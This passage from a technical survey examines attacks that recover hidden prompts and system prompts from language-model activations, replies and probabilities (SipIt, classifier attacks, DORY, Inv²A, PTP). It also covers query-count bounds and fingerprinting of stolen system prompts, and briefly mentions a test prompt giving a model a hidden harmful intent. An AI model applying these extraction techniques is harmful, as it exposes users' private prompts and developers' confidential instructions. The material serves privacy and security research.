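The proof treats the distance between the two vectors as a function of the model's weights. If every operation in the model is real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), that function is either zero for all possible weights or zero only on a set that random weights have zero probability of falling in. A single example of weights that give the two prompts different vectors rules out the first case, and such an example is easy to construct. The proof then shows that training can't move the weights into that set.

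The theorem has several assumptions:

- The model generates text from left to right, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length.
- Its components are real-analytic. Common activation functions such as GELU qualify, but functions with a sharp corner don't.
- Training starts from random weights drawn from a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps, the usual small adjustments to the weights, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

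These assumptions exclude quantization, because rounding the weights or the vectors can make two different values equal. This matters because many hosts quantize their models. The theorem also shows only that two vectors differ, and an attacker couldn't use a difference too small for a computer to represent. But when Nikolaou and colleagues ran billions of comparisons on six models, they found no collisions, and the distance between even the closest pairs was well above their threshold of 10⁻⁶.

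The map is one-to-one, but that doesn't make it easy to reverse. The theorem covers the last position's vector alone, while the paper's algorithm, SipIt, requires the vectors at every position and works through them from left to right, much as the matching attacks do. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for inverting the last vector alone to future work. The owner of Machine 4 has the vectors at every position and doesn't need such a method, but someone whose machine holds only the final layer would need one, at least to recover the prompt exactly.

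### Without the weights

The matching attacks all depend on running the earlier layers. Luo and colleagues study an adversary that attacks without running them. It hosts a server in the chain and, like any other participant, can submit its own prompts. It records the vectors that reach its server from these prompts, which gives it pairs of vectors and known tokens. It then uses the pairs to train a classifier, a small network that predicts the token behind a single vector.

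This works because each vector depends mainly on the token at its own position, although all the earlier tokens also affect it. Luo and colleagues compared "Look at the dog sitting on the floor" with the same sentence about a cat. After the first layer, the vectors differed greatly at the fourth position, where the animal appears, and only slightly at later positions. The classifier can therefore handle each position separately, and a mistake on one token hardly affects the others.

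They test three adversaries with different amounts of data and query budgets. A query budget is the number of tokens the adversary sends through the model to build its training set. The figures below are for Phi-3.5, a Microsoft model with a vocabulary of 32,064 tokens.

| Adversary | Training text | Query budget in the test | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Same kind as the victim's prompts | 2.4 million (no limit) | Over 90% at every depth |
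| Second | A different kind, plus random sequences | 73 million (no limit) | 92–97% near the start, 81–84% just before the final layer |
| Third | None, only random tokens | 32,064, or one per vocabulary item | 87% to over 99% near the start, 13–33% just before the final layer |

The second adversary needs the random sequences because its classifier can't identify a token that was missing from its training data. On GPT-2, a classifier trained on Wikipedia text recovered 98% of tokens from other Wikipedia text, but only 61% from a set of questions in which about a quarter of the tokens were missing from the training data. Placing each missing token at the end of 256 random sequences fixed most of the problem. The extra queries are affordable. At OpenAI's late-2024 prices for GPT-4o, 73 million tokens would have cost about $183.

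Luo and colleagues say the third adversary typically reaches accuracies above 50%, which is true for the earlier layers but too high for the last ones. Deep in the model, the groups of vectors for different tokens spread out and overlap, and one example per token isn't enough to separate them. With sixteen times the budget, the scores just before the final layer rose to between 31% and 48%.

A machine in Machine 4's position would do better than that, because it receives vectors from about three-quarters of the way through the model. In the paper's closest match, GPT-2 at layer 29 of 36 with eight times the minimum budget, the third adversary recovered between 45% and 67% of the tokens, depending on the kind of text.

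### Activations against text

Luo and colleagues directly compare attacks on activations with attacks on replies, using prompts that contain names, dates and other personal details. Their text-only attack, Zhang and colleagues' method, recovered 39% of the tokens for Phi-3.5, 30% for Llama-3.2 and 21% for GPT-2. The second adversary, working from the vectors just before the final layer, recovered between 81% and 84%. Token accuracy can understate the success of a text-only attack, which may get the meaning right in different words, but the attack on activations also scored higher on cosine similarity, at 0.85 to 0.94 against 0.56 to 0.62. However, the training data put the text-only attack at a disadvantage, because both attacks were trained only on Wikipedia text and Zhang and colleagues' method performs poorly on unfamiliar kinds of prompt.

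Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) report a much closer result in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*. Their attack resembles the first stage of Qu and colleagues' method. For deep layers, it builds each starting vector as a mixture of a few thousand basic vectors, which keeps the search stable where a direct search fails. They compared it with Zhang and colleagues' method on 479 prompts of at most 63 tokens, given to a 32-layer version of Llama 2. All scores in the table are out of 100.

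| What the attack uses | Exact match | Token F1 | BLEU | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled replies | 16.2 | 75.9 | 55.0 | 93.3 |
| Activations at layer 2 | 52.6 | 88.2 | 74.9 | 94.2 |
| Activations at layer 8 | 48.2 | 82.6 | 77.4 | 91.0 |
| Activations at layer 16 | 31.7 | 69.1 | 59.9 | 83.7 |
| Activations at layer 24 | 27.4 | 75.3 | 65.5 | 88.1 |
| Activations at layer 32 | 4.0 | 56.0 | 32.7 | 81.3 |

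When a model is split equally across four machines, layer 24 corresponds to the last one. At that layer, the attack using activations produced more exact matches and a higher BLEU score than the text-only attack, about the same token F1, and a lower cosine similarity. At layer 32, the text-only attack did better on every measure. On their own, these figures would cast doubt on the third step of the objection.

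These results are better evidence about this attack than about activations in general. Dong and colleagues assume that a brute-force search is impractical for the adversary, but checking one token at a time makes the search manageable. Thomas and colleagues showed this when they decoded 99.7% of prompts at layer 26 of another 32-layer Llama model. The text-only method in the comparison was also strong, because Zhang and colleagues designed it to use 64 replies to each hidden prompt, while the final client has only one.

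Long prompts should widen the gap. A one-line summary of a ten-page document leaves out most of its details, but the last machine still receives a vector for every token in the document. From the middle layer of Llama-3-8B, Dong and colleagues recovered a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens with a token F1 of 86.9. They didn't recover any of their longest prompts exactly, because wrong tokens were scattered through the text.

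### Where the text-only case still fits

The objection holds for the machine Ye and colleagues describe. If that machine runs any of the model's ordinary layers and the weights are public, its owner has a much better source for recovering the prompt than the reply.

The text-only experiment still sets a lower bound on how much of the prompt the final client can recover, because a client with both the vectors and the reply can ignore the vectors and run the same attack on the reply. But a low score for a text-only attack wouldn't show that a distributed system keeps prompts private.

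Computing time is a weaker argument for the text-only assumption. An attack on activations may need thousands of runs through the earlier layers for each prompt, while a trained inverse model can process a reply quickly. But the attacker can record the vectors and work on them later, with no deadline.

The text-only assumption better fits the reader of a public post, a colleague who receives a forwarded summary, or a company that stores finished replies, since none of them has the activations. Encryption could put a participant in the same position by hiding the vectors from a machine that still receives the reply. Ye and colleagues measured the relevant risk for all of these cases, and only the label "final client" is misleading. Some people outside the pipeline do receive activations. Dong and colleagues give the example of an outside auditor who monitors a model's internal vectors for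 signs of factual errors or misuse and could use those vectors to read the prompts.

Work in 2026 has strengthened the case that internal data reveal prompts. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) attacks schemes that scramble a model's key-value cache, the stored results that let it avoid reprocessing earlier tokens. Against one scheme, KV-Cloak, a single test with a repeated token undid the scrambling. The attack then recovered every token, though not always the order, across eleven models with up to 32 billion parameters. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) studies the last layer of GPT-2 and treats recovery as a problem with one correct answer, where the only difficulty is computing it efficiently. Both papers concern text, and it is less clear how well recovery works for models that also accept images. An image usually enters the model as continuous vectors, so the attacker has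 no finite list of tokens to try, and the one-to-one theorem doesn't apply because it assumes a finite vocabulary. Any text in the same prompt still consists of ordinary tokens, but an attacker matching them from left to right would first have to account for any image that came before them.

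## How much one reply or many replies can reveal in principle

An adversary who has only text has to consider which prompts could have led to the observed replies and how common those prompts are, because they can't match guesses against vectors one position at a time. Probability theory gives a standard way to combine these two considerations, and it shows how much each extra reply can reveal about the prompt.

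### From guesses to probabilities

For a single reply y, Bayes' theorem gives

P(x | y) ∝ P(x) P(y | x)

The left side is the probability that x was the hidden prompt, given the reply. P(x) is the prior, how likely the adversary considered x before seeing the reply. P(y | x) is the likelihood, the probability that the target model would write exactly this reply to x. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The adversary multiplies the prior by the likelihood for each candidate prompt, then scales the results so they add up to one.

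Someone with the model's weights can calculate the likelihood of an observed reply given a candidate prompt by running the prompt followed by the reply through the model and multiplying the probabilities of the reply's tokens. Without the weights, they have to estimate the likelihood from sampled replies.

If the adversary sees N resampled replies to the same prompt, the likelihoods multiply:

P(x | y₁, …, y_N) ∝ P(x) × P(y₁ | x) × … × P(y_N | x)

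For a system prompt probed with different queries, the formula becomes

P(x | y₁, …, y_N) ∝ P(x) × P(y₁ | x ⊕ u₁) × … × P(y_N | x ⊕ u_N)

Multiplying is correct because, for any given prompt, each reply is a separate random draw, provided that every query starts a new conversation.

The prior appears only once in each formula, while every reply contributes its own factor. The prior can therefore determine the answer when there is only one reply, but it hardly matters when there are many.

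### How much of a recovery is a good guess?

In the "Bogota" example, suppose people ask for the capital of Colombia 100 times as often as they ask for any city in Colombia, and the model answers "Bogota" every time to the first question and half the time to the second. After seeing the reply, the adversary should favor the capital question by 200 to 1. A factor of 100 in those odds comes from the prior, and only a factor of 2 comes from the reply. The reply rules out questions about other countries, but the adversary chooses between the two remaining prompts mostly by guessing what people usually ask.

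Such guesses are usually right, so they raise average scores. But they fail on unusual prompts, which is a problem for anyone using those scores to judge privacy, because the sensitive part of a prompt is often the unusual part.

A trained inverse model learns a prior from its training prompts. Ye and colleagues tested several attacks on Anthropic HH, a dataset whose prompts differ markedly from the training prompts. Across four target models, Zhang and colleagues' method lost about two-thirds of its BLEU score, and Ye and colleagues' attack lost between 25% and 58%. GPT-4o, given only four example replies with their prompts, lost between nothing and about a third.

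The trained attacks would show this pattern if they relied partly on learned expectations about the kind of prompt. The pattern doesn't prove that they do, because unfamiliar prompts also produce unfamiliar replies, which an inverse model may interpret less well. A more direct test would be to score the model's prompt predictions when it is given no reply.

### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical service runs on one of two equally likely system prompts, A and B. When a customer asks for a dinner idea, the reply contains the phrase "easy to make" with probability 0.6 under A and 0.4 under B. The adversary observes only whether the phrase appears.

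One reply with the phrase multiplies the odds in favor of A by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The odds were even, so the adversary is now 60% confident in A. A reply without the phrase would divide the odds by 1.5.

To find out how many replies it takes to be nearly certain, it helps to use logarithms, which turn multiplying into adding. If A is the true prompt, each reply adds on average

0.6 × ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ 0.081

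to the logarithm of the odds. The unit is the nat, which measures information using natural logarithms. This average is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions of replies. Odds of 99 to 1 correspond to ln 99, or about 4.6 nats, so the adversary needs about 4.6/0.081, or 57 replies. The exact average is about 59, because the adversary has to wait for a whole-number lead of 12 replies with the phrase over replies without it.

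If the adversary finds a better question, which produces a telltale phrase with probability 0.95 under A and 0.05 under B, each reply provides 2.65 nats of evidence on average, and two replies that agree are enough to distinguish A from B.

| | First query | Better query |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the phrase under A and under B | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.95 and 0.05 |
| Confidence in A after one reply with the phrase | 60% | 95% |
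| Average evidence per reply | 0.081 nats | 2.65 nats |
| Replies needed for odds of 99 to 1 | About 57 | About 2 |
| Replies needed if B was nine times as likely at the start | About 84 | About 3 |

In the last row, the prior is misleading, and an adversary who can keep asking the first question needs 27 more replies to make up for it. If the adversary has only one reply, seeing the phrase raises the probability of A from 10% to only 14%, so B still looks like the better guess.

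### Adding up evidence from real replies

A real reply contains much more than one phrase, so it can provide more than 0.081 nats. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, applied the formula for varied queries to six known prompts. One told the model that it loved owls, for instance, and another gave it a secret desire to harm the user but told it to act helpful and honest. Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, answered everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier hands over $20 too much in change. Amram removed every answer that gave the prompt away, then added up the log-likelihoods of the remaining answers under each candidate prompt.

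Ten answers were enough to pick the right prompt every time when Amram used the exact prompts and the same model's probabilities. Amram also tried the model's base version, from before its training as an assistant, with a short description of each prompt instead of the exact wording. This setup picked the right prompt 50% of the time after ten answers and 56% after thirty, compared with 17% for random guessing.

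The base model's scores were also overconfident. Amram found that evidence from single answers was typically only about 0.3 times as strong as the scores implied, so a score of 4.6 nats, which should mean odds of 99 to 1, would mean odds of about 4 to 1. The original model's scores were roughly right. An adversary who downloads weights that don't quite match the service's could likewise be too sure of a wrong prompt.

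### When different prompts give the same reply

Ye and colleagues point out that the prompts "3-1" and "1+1" both yield "2". If every possible reply is as likely under one prompt as under the other, the likelihoods cancel out and the odds between the two prompts stay at their prior value, however many replies the adversary has. This can easily happen at a temperature of zero, where the model would answer "2" to both prompts every time.

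A new query may separate prompts that resampling can't. The system prompts "Always reply in English" and "Reply in the user's language" could produce identical behavior as long as the adversary writes in English, but a single question in French would probably tell them apart. A role that appears only after a trigger word is a harder version of the same problem. This problem may also partly explain why Zhang and colleagues' scores levelled off after about 64 outputs.

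*Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) draws a similar distinction for assistants that keep a hidden profile of their user. If an assistant's restaurant recommendation suggests that the user follows a certain diet, rerunning the request can show that the choice wasn't a fluke. Checking whether the same diet explains its choices in a different task is a stronger test.

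At ordinary temperatures, two different prompts almost never have exactly the same output distribution. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, extend Nikolaou and colleagues' one-to-one theorem from a model's final vector to its next-token probabilities. They use this to show that the true prompt x fits its own replies better than any other prompt x′. For replies drawn from x, the average value of −log P(y | x′) equals

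H(x) + KL(x, x′)

where H(x) is the randomness of the replies themselves, which is the same for every guess, and KL(x, x′) is the KL divergence from the worked example. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the smallest possible value belongs to x alone.

The proof assumes sampling at a temperature of 1 from the full distribution, with no filtering of replies. It also relies on the assumptions of the original theorem, including exact arithmetic. The result concerns the average over all possible replies, so with a limited sample, a wrong prompt can fit better than the true one by chance.

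Two prompts may also differ too little in their output probabilities for an adversary to tell them apart in practice. Suppose "3-1" gave "2" with probability 0.9999 and "1+1" gave it with probability 0.9998. An adversary who recorded only whether each answer was "2" would need about 150,000 replies to reach odds of 99 to 1 on which prompt was used.

### Finding the prompt that fits best

The true prompt may fit best, but the adversary still has to find it among an enormous number of possible texts. Hu and colleagues tried this search with 10,000 number sequences from a model whose system prompt told it to love a certain animal. Their method found a prompt naming the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. The true prompt still fit better, with an average loss of 0.410 against 0.437 (lower is better), so the search had recovered the gist of the prompt but not its wording.

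Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, took 100 replies to each of 100 prompts and searched for the text that made those replies most likely. The search often returned gibberish instead of the original prompt, and the gibberish matched the original's replies more closely than a sensible paraphrase did. For "Describe the star formation process", GPT-4 used the replies to generate "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a KL divergence of 16.3 from the original. A garbled string containing "of stars" had a divergence of only 4.4.

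The prior helps here too, because very few developers write gibberish. An adversary who gives such strings a very low P(x) can discard them even when they fit the replies well. If the divergence of 4.4 per reply is in nats, someone who had both prompts could also usually tell them apart after one or two replies. The search returned the gibberish only because it never reached the original.

Someone who sees activations might find it easier to tell such pairs apart. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) compared natural prompts with optimized strings that have similar effects. In models trained to follow instructions, the internal predictions for the two diverged in the middle layers and converged again only in the last few.

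### A bound on the number of queries

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, propose a general minimum for the number of queries an attacker needs. Let T be the fact the attacker wants to learn and Z what one query returns. The mutual information I(Z; T) measures how much a single observation reduces uncertainty about T on average, in bits. For an error rate of at most ε, their bound is

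N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I(Z; T)

An attacker who learns half a bit per query needs at least 14 queries to reach an error rate of 1%. Doubling the information leaked per query halves this minimum, and cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.01% only doubles it.

The bound rests on three main assumptions:

- The hidden fact stays the same throughout the attack.
- The randomness in each reply is independent of the hidden fact and of earlier replies.
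- I is the most that any single query can leak. The attacker may choose each query in light of the previous replies.

The formula can't be a strict minimum when there are only two candidates. In the worked example, the better query leaks 0.71 bits per reply, so the formula requires at least ten replies for an error rate of 1%. But an adversary who goes with the majority of three replies is wrong only 0.7% of the time. The flaw is in the last step of the proof. Choosing between two equally likely prompts takes at most one bit of information, but the formula requires log₂(1/ε) bits, or 6.6 bits here.

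*Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same expression is sufficient in this situation. The paper's measure of how far apart two distributions are equals I when the two candidates are equally likely. For two candidates, the formula therefore gives a number of replies that guarantees success, though fewer may be enough. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) gives the minimum number up to a constant factor, including when the candidates have unequal priors.

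Reconstructing a prompt means choosing among many candidates, and there the approach works better. For K equally likely prompts, Kaneko and Baldwin also derive

N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I(Z; T)

If there are a million candidate prompts and each reply reveals half a bit about the hidden one, an adversary needs at least 38 replies to identify it with a 1% error rate. A simpler formula gives 14, a valid but looser minimum. At this error rate, the simpler formula becomes valid once there are a little over 200 candidates.

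### Do measured query counts fit?

To test attacks on system prompts, Kaneko and Baldwin started with 20 handwritten requests that directly asked the model to reveal its instructions. The attacks rewrote these until the model complied or the number of requests reached 2,000. An attack succeeded if the text it extracted scored at least 0.80 on ROUGE-L, a measure based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in order. The setup lists five open models for this task, from the OLMo 2 and Llama 4 families.

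If the number of queries is inversely proportional to the leak, plotting one against the other on logarithmic scales should give a line with a slope of −1. For attacks that adapted to earlier replies, the slopes for these five models ranged from −0.97 to −1.03. Attacks that only paraphrased the original requests had slopes between −0.32 and 0.13. These slopes are averages over system-prompt leakage and two other kinds of attack, one on safety rules and one on deleted knowledge. Across all the attacks, attackers needed about a thousand queries to succeed when they saw only the answer text, and about a hundred when they also saw logits.

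The fit is close, but it supports the proportional relationship more than the bound itself. The slope would still be −1 if the true minimum were a quarter of what the formula gives. The experiment also measured something slightly different from the theory, which treats T as a fixed secret that the attacker infers bit by bit. The estimate of I used a label for whether the attack had succeeded, and the count stopped when the model output its prompt. An adversary who asks only ordinary questions and pieces the prompt together from the replies might need a very different number of questions.

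### Checking for a prompt you already know

Sometimes the person asking already has the prompt, such as a developer who suspects that a rival service is running a stolen copy. The question then has a yes-or-no answer. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this that needs only text from the suspect service.

The developer sends 25 queries to their own service, collects three replies to each, and averages the three embeddings. They do the same with an unrelated prompt from the same field and with the suspect service. A query counts as a vote for copying if the suspect's replies are closer to the developer's than the unrelated prompt's replies are. The comparison with an unrelated prompt is necessary because any two services will give somewhat similar replies to the same question. The test uses 75 replies from the suspect and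 150 that the developer can generate privately.

Chen and colleagues tested it on four commercial models using reworded copies of prompts, generating 288,000 replies. They report AUC, here the chance that a random query shows a larger gap for a copy than for an unrelated prompt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUC averaged 0.876 when both services ran the same model and 0.725 when they ran different ones.

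The choice of query mattered a great deal. The prompt explained only 1.7% of the variation in replies on MMLU, whose exam questions mostly have one standard answer, but 42.9% on math word problems, where a prompt can change how the model sets out its steps. Choosing the MMLU questions on which the developer's prompt and the unrelated prompt differed most raised the AUC from 0.878 to 0.980 on questions held back for testing.

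When the suspect service was using a copy, 78.6% of queries voted correctly. If the votes are independent, a majority vote over 25 queries would catch more than 99.9% of copies. Chen and colleagues expect an unrelated prompt to show an average gap of about zero, so its votes might split evenly. In that case, a simple majority would also wrongly flag about half of the services that weren't using a copy. Requiring at least 18 of the 25 votes would reduce that share to about 2%, but would catch only about 85% of copies.

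Counting votes also discards the strength of each piece of evidence. Richter and colleagues show that halving the distance between two distributions, by their measure, doubles the number of samples that guarantees a correct answer if the tester adds up log-likelihoods, but quadruples it if the tester uses majority voting. This may help explain why the test uses 75 replies to answer a yes-or-no question, while Amram needed ten when using exact probabilities to choose among six prompts.

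A thief who knows about the test can also disguise the copy. When Chen and colleagues added one sentence asking for a formal academic tone, the AUC fell from 0.978 to 0.547 on a task with very short answers (judging whether one sentence follows from another). It barely changed on MMLU.

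## Attacks built for a single output

Someone who finds one reply in a forwarded email can't ask for another to see which parts stay the same. If a list of business ideas mentions data analytics, the user may have asked about it, or the model may have generated it at random. Li and Klabjan encountered this problem when they asked GPT-3.5 to guess a prompt about start-up ideas from a single reply. The guess included customer service, data analytics and cybersecurity, none of which was in the prompt. When they supplied five replies to the same prompt, the guess no longer mentioned customer service or data analytics, and it included details from the prompt that were absent from the first guess, such as "two" and "AI".

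With only one reply, an attacker needs another way to separate the prompt's influence from chance. The attacker can study many replies to known prompts beforehand to learn what usually varies. They can also check guesses against the target model or rely more heavily on the prior.

### Early attempts and how many replies they used

Morris and colleagues worked mainly with next-token probabilities, but for comparison they also trained a text-only model, the "sample inverter", to guess a prompt from one reply by the chat version of Llama 2. It reached a BLEU of 25.6 and a token F1 of 65.1, and recovered no prompts exactly. Their main attack, which used the probabilities for one next token, reached a BLEU of 58.3 and recovered 23.4% of prompts exactly. The cosine similarity scores were much closer, at 90.2 for the sample inverter and 93.6 for the main attack, which suggests that the sample inverter's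 guesses usually matched the prompt's subject but not its wording.

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *DORY*, also use one reply, but their attack needs the probability of every token in it as well as the text. They noticed that target models are more confident when they repeat words from the prompt. They measured uncertainty as −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token it chose. Uncertainty was 40% to 61% lower for words that appeared in both the prompt and the reply than for other words in the reply. The attack uses this in four steps:

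1. A language model reads a few example replies with their prompts, then drafts a prompt for the new reply.
2. The attack picks out a key sentence from the reply and keeps the tokens whose uncertainty is below the reply's average. These form a "hint" of words that were probably in the prompt.
3. It runs the draft through the target model and collects the confident words from the new reply in the same way. Any that are missing from the hint count as "noise", or probable mistakes in the draft.
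4. The language model writes a final version using the reply, the draft, the hint and the noise.

On prompts from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, the hint and the noise raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on BLEU-1, which counts only single words, from 28.4 to 43.2. A score for similarity in meaning barely changed, from 78.9 to 78.6, so the attack recovered more of the right words without getting closer to the sense of the prompt. But on a set of math questions, the similarity score rose from 81.9 to 85.2.

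Most readers of a published reply can't use DORY because it needs the probabilities of the output tokens. These depend on the hidden prompt, so a reader can't calculate them from the text, even with the model's weights. The service may return them to the person who sent the prompt, but that person already knows the prompt. DORY is better suited to the final client in distributed inference, which computes the probabilities when it picks the tokens.

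Li and Klabjan's full method, reverse prompt engineering, scores each candidate prompt against all five observed replies by averaging the mean and maximum word overlap, so it isn't a single-output attack. With only one reply, the mean and maximum would be equal, and a candidate could score well by matching a detail that the target model had generated at random.

### Inv²A: the target model as decoder

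Ye and colleagues' attack, Inv²A, is based on the idea that the target model, having learned to turn prompts into replies, already contains much of what an inverse model needs. The simplest test of this idea is to feed the reply back into the model and treat its output as the prompt. This failed in a test on GPT-2, with a BLEU score of 4.75.

Ye and colleagues still see signs of a hidden inverse. When they trained GPT-2 to answer Alpaca prompts more confidently, the probability it assigned to the original prompts given the replies also rose. However, training on Alpaca could raise that probability simply by teaching the model what Alpaca prompts look like.

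Their solution is to add a trained encoder in front of the target model. The attack then works like this:

1. The encoder, taken from a small Google model called T5, reads the reply and turns it into vectors. A projection layer converts them to the size that the target model uses. In symbols, c = Proj(Enc(y)).
2. The attack looks up the reply's tokens in the target model's own embedding layer and places those vectors in front of c.
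3. The target model receives the combined vectors in place of a prompt and writes the reconstruction, one token at a time.

Training updates only the encoder and the projection layer, which together have about 113 million parameters. The target model's 7 billion parameters stay frozen.

Training begins with what Ye and colleagues call alignment. They draw four replies to each training prompt and teach the encoder to give them similar vectors. This is contrastive learning, and for a reply y the quantity to minimize is

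−(1/|D|) Σ log [ exp(s(y, y⁺)/t) / Σ exp(s(y, y′)/t) ]

Here s measures how similar two encodings are, and t is a constant. The outer sum runs over the set D of replies y⁺ to the same prompt as y. The inner sum runs over those replies and a set of replies to other prompts. The result is small when y's encoding is much closer to the encodings of replies to the same prompt than to those of replies to other prompts.

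This step partly makes up for the attacker having only one reply. By comparing several replies to the same known prompt, the encoder can learn which features depend on the prompt and which vary by chance. During the attack, it applies what it learned to the single reply.

The next phase, reinforcement, is supervised learning despite its name. The attack reconstructs training prompts from their replies, and training reduces the difference between the reconstructions and the true prompts. Training first updates only the projection layer, on 20% of the data, and then updates the encoder and projection layer together on the other 80%.

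There is also an optional search for replies that the attack handles badly. The target model rewrites the reply in different words, and the attack inverts each rewrite. It then keeps the rewrite ỹ that gives the largest value of

P(y | f⁻¹(ỹ))

It chooses the recovered prompt that makes the original reply most likely. This probability is the likelihood in Bayes' theorem, although the candidates already reflect a prior because they come from a trained model. The search still needs only one output from the hidden prompt, since the rewrites aren't new replies to it.

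### What Inv²A recovered

Ye and colleagues tested the attack on the chat version of Llama 2, using 500 test prompts from each of eight instruction datasets. The table gives averages over the eight datasets, without the optional search. "Judge" is the percentage of "yes" answers from GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues' method, output2prompt, trains a separate T5 model to map replies to prompts, and in this test it had only one reply per prompt.

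| Method | BLEU | Token F1 | Cosine similarity | Judge | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with four examples | 26.8 | 51.7 | 75.3 | 65.4 | 4.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 35.3 | 60.2 | 77.1 | 59.5 | 4.0 |
| Inv²A | 41.8 | 65.9 | 82.1 | 74.5 | 10.4 |

Inv²A's lead in exact matches comes almost entirely from one dataset, ArXiv Math, where it recovered 44% of the prompts exactly and Zhang and colleagues' method recovered none. Across the other seven datasets, Inv²A averaged 5.6% and Zhang and colleagues' method averaged 4.6%. The latter's reconstructions on ArXiv Math were still very close, with a BLEU of 82.6, which suggests that a small formatting difference prevented an exact match every time.

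Two of the paper's examples are math prompts that begin with the same sentence, "You are an AI Assistant expertise in math." If the whole dataset shares this opening, the repetition would help explain why both methods scored so highly on it. Inv²A's lead in BLEU is more reliable, because it grows from 6.4 to 7.0 points without ArXiv Math.

Ye and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the attack. These tests start from a lower score than the main results, so the differences between the rows matter more than the scores.

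| Version | BLEU | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attack | 35.2 | 6.7 |
| Without the reply's own vectors | 16.5 | 0.2 |
| No encoder, target model shown four examples | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| No encoder, target model trained with LoRA to invert replies | 26.5 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2 as the decoder | 33.4 | 6.6 |
| No contrastive training | 33.9 | 6.4 |
| One round of the optional search | 36.0 | 7.1 |
| Two rounds of the optional search | 36.1 | 7.1 |

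The encoder and the unprocessed reply beside it both matter a great deal. Contrastive training, the step designed to deal with random variation, adds only 1.3 points. Replacing the decoder with Qwen2 lowers the score by less than two points, which fits poorly with the theory behind the attack. If the inverse were a special property of the target model, a different decoder should do much worse. A simpler explanation is that any capable language model is good at writing plausible prompts once an encoder has supplied the topic.

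Inv²A's encoder was trained on replies from Llama 2 7B, and its training data did not include the Anthropic HH prompts. When Inv²A was tested on those prompts with four other target models, its BLEU scores were only 11.5 to 30.4, and it recovered between 0.8% and 6.3% of the prompts exactly.

GPT-4o, with no training for the task, scored 10.1 to 29.6 and recovered more prompts exactly than Inv²A did for two of the four targets. A current model would probably guess better than GPT-4o, which is old by now, so a specially trained encoder may no longer have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts.

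### A target model tuned on the test datasets

The main experiment attacked Ye and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama 2, not the public version. The extra training probably made the replies more informative about the prompts. It may also have helped reconstruct the prompts, because the same tuned model serves as the decoder and had already been trained on thousands of prompts in the right style.

The fine-tuning data may also overlap with the test data. Alpaca has about 52,000 prompts, and the appendix describes the 50,000 used for fine-tuning as a random sample of the original dataset. It does not mention any step to exclude the test prompts. If they were not excluded, the decoder was trained on nearly all of the Alpaca prompts it was later tested on, and the scores would be too high.

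The setup could describe a company that tunes a model for one narrow kind of request and runs it on machines whose owners can get the tuned weights, but it describes a general assistant poorly. The test on the quantized Llama 2, where Inv²A led by only about one BLEU point, is closer to ordinary use.

### PTP: a model that writes backwards

While Inv²A reuses a model that already knows a lot about language, Suhail and colleagues train an inverse model from random weights. Their method, PTP, stands for previous-token prediction, the reverse of what a normal language model does:

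P(yₜ₋₁ | yₜ, yₜ₊₁, …)

The researchers reverse the token order of the passages that the target model generated from each token in its vocabulary, then train the inverse model on the reversed passages in the usual way. One passage about the health benefits of chocolate then starts "? body the affect it does how and".

These passages don't mark where a prompt ends and a reply begins. The inverse model learns that from a second round of training on 400 prompts from ShareGPT. The target model answers each prompt, and the researchers join the prompt to the reply and reverse the result. To attack a new reply, they feed it in backwards, and the inverse model continues past the reply's first word to generate the prompt, also backwards. Training on the 400 examples without the generated passages didn't produce a useful inverse model.

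They tested PTP on 100 other ShareGPT prompts, mainly with Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model from Alibaba.

| Target model | Attack | BLEU | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, chat version | PTP | 63.1 | 86.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, chat version | Zhang and colleagues' method, trained on 30,000 prompts and then the same 400 | 40.6 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, base version | PTP | 40.6 | 74.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat version | PTP with a Qwen-based inverse model | 17 | 84 |

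Zhang and colleagues' method did slightly better on meaning, but PTP recovered much more of the wording. This advantage depends on a match between the two models. PTP's BLEU score fell to 17 on replies from Llama 2, which splits text into different tokens from Qwen.

The paper also reports an "exact match" of 64.8 for the chat version of Qwen, but this isn't comparable to Inv²A's 10.4. The paper's token F1 for the same test is 63.6, and under the usual definitions token F1 can't be lower than exact match, because an identical prompt scores 1 on both, while any other prompt scores 0 on exact match and at least 0 on F1.

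Appendix B defines exact match in the usual way, as a check that the two prompts are identical. But with 100 test prompts, this check should give a whole-number percentage, and Appendix F describes many exact-match scores as "close to 1", which makes sense only for a graded score. The figure may be the share of tokens that match in the right position. The token F1 also looks unusual, because Zhang and colleagues' method scores 21.0 on it but 69.9 on words shared in order. BLEU and cosine similarity are safer to compare, although the test sets still differ.

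PTP's reconstructions also fell mostly into two groups. Many were nearly perfect, a smaller group recovered little more than the prompt's topic, and fewer still were in between. The average BLEU of 63 therefore doesn't show how much of a typical user's prompt the attack would recover.

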